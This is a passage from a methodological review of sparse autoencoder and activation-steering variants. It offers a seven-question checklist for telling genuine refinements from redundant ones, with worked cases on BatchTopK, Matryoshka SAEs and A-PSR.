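SAE research has had some of the same problems. In one test of the Gated SAE, for example, most of the ReLU baseline's latents were dead. The SAE designs that replaced ReLU also differ much less from one another than from ReLU, just as the four gap-based methods all beat plain fine-tuning by a wide margin but were hard to tell apart.

Interpretability differs mainly in having no agreed final score. Search researchers could check whether a system found the right documents. A re-test of SAEs could tune every design equally and still not settle which dictionary is best, because reconstruction predicts the other metrics poorly and several of those are unreliable. This makes it harder to expose false progress and harder to prove that a variant is redundant, since one that shows no gain on today's metrics may help with something they do not measure.

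Steering is closer to preference optimisation, because in both cases researchers can judge the text the model writes. Re-tests of steering methods can therefore be more decisive, and SteerScope has already changed the ranking of some leading methods. But users disagree about how much fluency or relevance they would give up for a stronger effect.

The work on language models also gives a rough idea of what to expect from combining SAE variants. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was about two-thirds of the predicted gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If SAE gains overlapped as much, using Gated SAEs and end-to-end training together would reduce the number of active latents to about 40 per cent (4^0.67 ≈ 2.5), rather than the 25 per cent expected if their gains multiplied. Nobody knows whether SAE gains overlap to the same degree.

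Scale could also matter, as it did for Matryoshka, whose advantage in removing unwanted signals was missing on the smaller language model. Researchers who test variants only on small models may reject some that would help on the models people most want to understand.

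## How a reader can tell refinement from redundancy

Seven questions, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to answer, can help a reader decide whether to use a new variant, build on it or ignore it. The reader can usually answer the first few from the paper itself, but the last ones depend on other people's tests, which may not exist yet.

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| 1. What differs when one formula covers both methods? | The equations and the training procedure |
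| 2. Does the paper measure the fault it claims to fix? | A measurement of that fault in both methods |
| 3. Is the comparison fair? | A recent, equally tuned baseline at the same compute and the same sparsity or side effects |
| 4. Is the gain larger than seed noise? | Several training runs, or a noise estimate from another study |
| 5. Do other groups find the gain on other models? | Head-to-head tests by people with no stake in the variant |
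| 6. Does the variant beat the simplest method at a real task? | A task outcome for a linear probe, a prompt or a difference in means |
| 7. Does it still help on top of earlier improvements? | Tests that add or remove one part, and later work that builds on it |

Published advice covers part of this list. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training any new SAE design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines, because many scores rise or fall with sparsity. They also warn against combining the metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary. Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score. Neither recommends a comparison with a method that needs no SAE.

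### One formula for both methods

A reader who writes the old and new methods as one formula can see how many things the new method changes, and so how many separate tests it needs. For example, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs both keep the pre-activations that reach a cut-off. The cut-off changes with each input in a TopK SAE but is fixed in a trained BatchTopK SAE. Only this selection rule differs, so a direct comparison of the two is enough.

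A-PSR is more complicated. Heyman and Vandeputte define its gate as

g(h) = ReLU(w · h + b)

If w = 0 and b = 1, the gate always equals 1 and the method just adds αv, like an ordinary steering vector. Difference in means is then one way to choose v. A-PSR differs from difference in means in three ways: it trains v to imitate a prompt, steers at every layer, and has a gate. A large gain for A-PSR therefore doesn't show that the gate works.

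A variant is redundant if its formula and training procedure are both the same as an existing method's. FastCAV meets this test when its two groups of examples are the same size. A shared formula alone does not make a variant redundant, because ProLU and JumpReLU SAEs use the same function but perform differently.

### Measuring the fault

Most variants come with an explanation of what is wrong with the older method. A better overall score does not confirm that explanation. Gated SAEs, for example, did remove shrinkage, but most of their gain had other causes.

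*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tests its explanation directly on artificial activations built from 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature could appear only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE, the latent for a parent feature stopped firing when one of its children was present, while in a Matryoshka SAE it kept firing. The absorption test on Gemma 2 2B found the same contrast in a real model.

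Heyman and Vandeputte started from the observation that a prompt changes the activations of some tokens strongly and barely touches others, which a constant vector cannot do. They measured how far each method's change to the activations was from the prompt's change:

relative error = ‖prompt's change − method's change‖ / ‖prompt's change‖

A method that did nothing would have an error of 1. When A-PSR steered Llama 3.2 3B towards sycophancy, its error from layer 10 onwards was clearly lower than the error between differently worded prompts for the same trait, so it imitates prompting closely. But constant vectors at every layer, trained the same way, also had low errors, so the gate is not essential for imitating prompting closely.

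The evidence for BatchTopK is less direct. Bussmann and colleagues showed that the number of latents the SAE uses varies from input to input, but they didn't show that the inputs with many latents were the ones TopK had reconstructed badly. Comparing errors input by input would have tested that.

### A fair baseline

A fair test matches variants on an outcome, such as L0 or the amount of damage to the text, because the same settings can have different effects. For example, the same sparsity penalty can produce different L0 values in two designs, and the same steering strength α can change a model by different amounts because the change, αv, also depends on the length of the steering vector v.

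To compare methods on personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its answers scored 80 out of 100 for coherence, then measured how strongly the answers expressed the trait. On three models, difference in means scored 46, 50 and 75 for trait expression, and A-PSR scored 99, 99 and 97.

A comparison can also be only partly matched. The Matryoshka SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order as their baselines, with the same hyperparameters, but training took about 50 per cent longer. Giving a BatchTopK SAE the extra time would probably not bring its absorption down to the Matryoshka level, since Ghosh and colleagues often found more absorption in SAEs trained for longer.

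Readers should also check whether the baseline's score comes from a new run or an older paper. Heyman and Vandeputte re-ran a method by Stolfo and colleagues that steers one layer with a difference in means. Gemma 2 2B followed 39.1 per cent of format instructions in the re-run, compared with 30.1 per cent in the original paper. With S-PSR, it followed 54.9 per cent, a lead of 15.8 points over the re-run. Using the older score would have raised that lead to 24.8 points.

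### Noise and consistency

Suppose a paper reports a gain of d on a metric whose minimum reliable difference is m. The true gain then probably lies between d − m and d + m. What follows depends on u, the smallest gain that would matter to the reader:

- If d − m is above zero, the gain is probably real.
- If d + m is below u, the variant is redundant for this purpose.
- Otherwise, the answer is not yet known.

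BatchTopK's lead of 0.017 over JumpReLU on one-latent sparse probing, for example, has a margin of error (m) of about 0.035. The true gain could be anywhere from −0.018 to 0.052, so a reader who cares about gains of 0.02 learns almost nothing. On the steadier sae-probes, where m is 0.004, a measured gain of 0.001 would put the true gain between −0.003 and 0.005, which would be good evidence that the variant is redundant for probing. Both ranges account only for scoring noise, and differences between training runs would widen them.

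A paper with one seed can still provide evidence if its results are consistent across settings. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK at three sparsity levels on each of two models. If the designs were equally good and the six comparisons independent, BatchTopK would have a (1/2)⁶ chance of winning all six, or about 1.6 per cent. The true probability is higher because comparisons between SAEs trained on the same data are not fully independent, but six wins are still much better evidence than one.

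Error ranges can also leave out the variation that matters most. Yang and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling concepts, which they say does not cover differences between training seeds. They did test the effect of the choice of training examples, by training each method on five different samples of 24 examples per concept. On Gemma 2 2B, A-PSR raised the overall score by 0.63 on average, with a typical standard deviation of 0.12 for a single concept, while difference in means raised it by only 0.03. A-PSR's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to an unusually good choice of examples.

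### Three cases

| Question | BatchTopK over TopK | Matryoshka over BatchTopK | A-PSR over difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differs | Cut-off is the same for all inputs | Loss also covers smaller dictionaries | Training of v, number of layers, gate |
| Fault measured | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Fair comparison | Yes | Same data, longer training | Same range of strengths, but more layers and training |
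| Larger than noise | Probably, for reconstruction | Yes, for absorption | Yes |
| Other groups and models | Confirming test shares an author | Another group, same language model | Another group, same language models |
| Beats the simplest method | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown against prompting once side effects count |
| Works with other improvements | Yes, in Matryoshka SAEs | Yes, in Gemma Scope 2 | Yes, with a prompt |
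| Verdict | Small refinement for reconstruction, task value not yet known | Trade-off | Refinement of steering vectors |

BatchTopK's gain over TopK is small and mostly disappears at higher L0 values. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the two did about equally well at single-latent probing. Someone who already has a good TopK SAE has little reason to replace it. The case for calling BatchTopK a refinement would be stronger if it clearly did better at some task, such as finding a hidden behaviour. It would be weaker if TopK proved better at recovering features in real models, as it was on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues.

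Whether Matryoshka SAEs are a refinement depends on what they are used for. They suit people who need a general latent to fire whenever its concept is present, though their reconstruction is slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same important latents reappear in other training runs or at other sparsity levels. If Matryoshka SAEs also had less absorption on concepts other than first letters, and auditors found more with them, the design would be a clear refinement for auditing. If auditors found just as much with a BatchTopK SAE, the lower absorption would have little practical value.

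A-PSR has the strongest case of the three. In the English test by Yang and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, it increased expression of the concept by 1.41, compared with 0.46 for difference in means. It also lost less relevance (0.20 compared with 0.38) and less fluency (0.10 compared with 0.14).

The gate contributed little to this, since on AxBench's larger model the trained all-layer vectors closed about nine-tenths of the gap without it. It mattered more when Heyman and Vandeputte steered four models to follow format instructions that were missing from the prompt. A plain trained vector at one layer achieved 11 to 19 per cent compliance, and adding a gate raised this to 55 to 66 per cent. However, they fixed the strength at 1 for both, and the plain vector might have done better at a higher strength.

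The most useful test missing from both studies' main results is difference in means applied at every layer. If its gain came close to A-PSR's, most of A-PSR's gain would be due to the number of layers. The single-layer S-PSR gives a partial answer. On the larger model, its overall gain was 0.93, compared with 0.35 for difference in means, but the gap was narrower on the smaller model, at 0.32 compared with 0.22. Compute could also affect which method a user chooses, since difference in means needs one pass through the examples and A-PSR needed 15 passes of training.

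### Verdicts between refinement and redundancy

A convenience gain saves work without improving the result. BatchTopK offers one over JumpReLU, because the user sets the average L0 directly. It offers none over TopK, which already allows this. To bring JumpReLU close to L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues needed penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. The ratio between the two models' penalties falls from 5 to 1.25, so a user could not just rescale the old penalties for a new model and would have to search again. The right evidence for a convenience gain is the number of trial runs or hours saved. Such a gain can disappear if the rival method becomes easier to use, as JumpReLU does with a penalty that aims for a target L0.

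A variant that improves one thing and worsens another is only interesting if the old method could not have reached the same combination by changing a setting. A steering variant that gives more of the concept and less fluency, for instance, may only match what the old method does at a higher steering strength. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0 values, so comparing designs at different L0 values could have credited nesting with an effect of sparsity. The Matryoshka comparison avoided this by using the same L0 for both designs.

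Some papers are useful for their replications even if the new method adds nothing. The A-PSR paper's re-run of Stolfo and colleagues' method came within about two points of the published result on two models and was six to nine points higher on the other two. Anyone who compares against that method needs to know this.

For most new variants, a reader should conclude that it is not yet known whether they are refinements or redundant. This conclusion is more useful when the reader also names the missing test, such as a trial on a second model or a comparison with a linear probe.

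### Reading only the abstract, tables and appendix

Most readers do not have time to study every paper in full. They can still answer several of the questions from three places.

- In the abstract, look for the metric and the rival behind each claim. A claim of better reconstruction is not a claim of better interpretability or a better task outcome. An admitted cost is a good sign, because it tells the reader which number to check.
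- In the tables, look for equal L0 or equal coherence, notes that mark copied results, error ranges, and rows that remove one part of the method. Check whether the gain appears in most rows or only a few.
- In the appendix, look for the number of seeds, how many settings the researchers tried for each method, the amount of training and the evaluation settings.

The abstract of the BatchTopK paper calls the method's performance "comparable" to JumpReLU's. The introduction says that BatchTopK consistently reconstructs better than JumpReLU, then mentions that JumpReLU can do less damage to a large model's predictions. Both descriptions are fair, but a reader who saw only the claim about reconstruction would overestimate the gain.

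Appendices often reveal choices that slightly favor the new method. The Matryoshka SAE paper tested both fixed and random nesting and kept the fixed version because it scored slightly better. Choosing the better of two versions inflates a score slightly through luck, but far too little to explain a roughly tenfold difference in absorption. Evaluation settings can matter more. When Chanin changed only the batch size used to train SCR's classifiers, the metric's correlation with known features varied between 0.54 and 0.79. SCR scores from papers with different settings may therefore not be comparable.

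Without an ablation, readers can't tell which part of a method produced the gain, though the method may still work. A researcher can use all of A-PSR without knowing what the gate contributes, but needs the ablation to borrow only the gate.

A gain measured on a single seed is also unconfirmed, though it may be real. The important comparison is between the gain and the usual variation between runs. A reader can also consider whether running more seeds was practical. Chanin trained SAEs on 300 million tokens in about three hours each on one H100, so three runs each of two designs would take about 18 hours. It is reasonable to expect that of a small variant whose whole case rests on a small gap, but not of a release the size of Gemma Scope.

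### When the questions give the wrong answer

Readers who applied these questions strictly would have rejected some good ideas. A group that could only run experiments on Pythia-160M would have seen no SCR advantage for Matryoshka SAEs, and one that judged by reconstruction would have rejected them whatever model it used. ProLU performed worse than TopK and Gated SAEs, but its activation function did well once researchers found a better way to train it.

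Testing one change at a time can also hide a benefit. The table shows AxBench scores that Heyman and Vandeputte report for all-layer steering on Gemma 2 2B.

| Training target | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| The text the model should write | 0.792 | 0.690 |
| The activations a prompt produces | 0.783 | 0.871 |

The score starts at 0.792. Changing only the training target makes almost no difference, and adding only the gate lowers the score. Making both changes raises it to 0.871. A researcher who tried each idea separately would probably have abandoned both. The table has no error ranges, so part of this pattern may be noise. On the larger model, the gate adds about 0.07 with either target.

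Reviewers face the same problem when they judge a paper with a small gain, and they have good reasons to be strict. Karvonen and colleagues caution that small gains in reconstruction do not necessarily make an SAE more useful, and Chanin warns that noisy scores lead researchers to spend effort on changes that only look better. If reviewers accept a result that was due to chance, the next group may adopt it as a baseline.

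But the same researchers give reasons to be lenient. Chanin writes that progress on SAE designs "requires stacking small improvements that the current suite cannot reliably detect". A reviewer who demanded a clear gain on today's benchmarks would reject some improvements the field needs. Karvonen and colleagues, discussing longer training, add that a small numerical improvement may come with a large qualitative one.

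Holding publication and adoption to different standards can reduce the conflict. A fair test with several seeds and a strong baseline is worth publishing even if it shows little or no gain, because others can combine the result with their own. Adoption needs more evidence, because a wrong choice can lead to retraining and missed concepts. If a variant fails on a small model, the reader can note what would justify testing it again, such as a larger model, a wider dictionary or a better training method.
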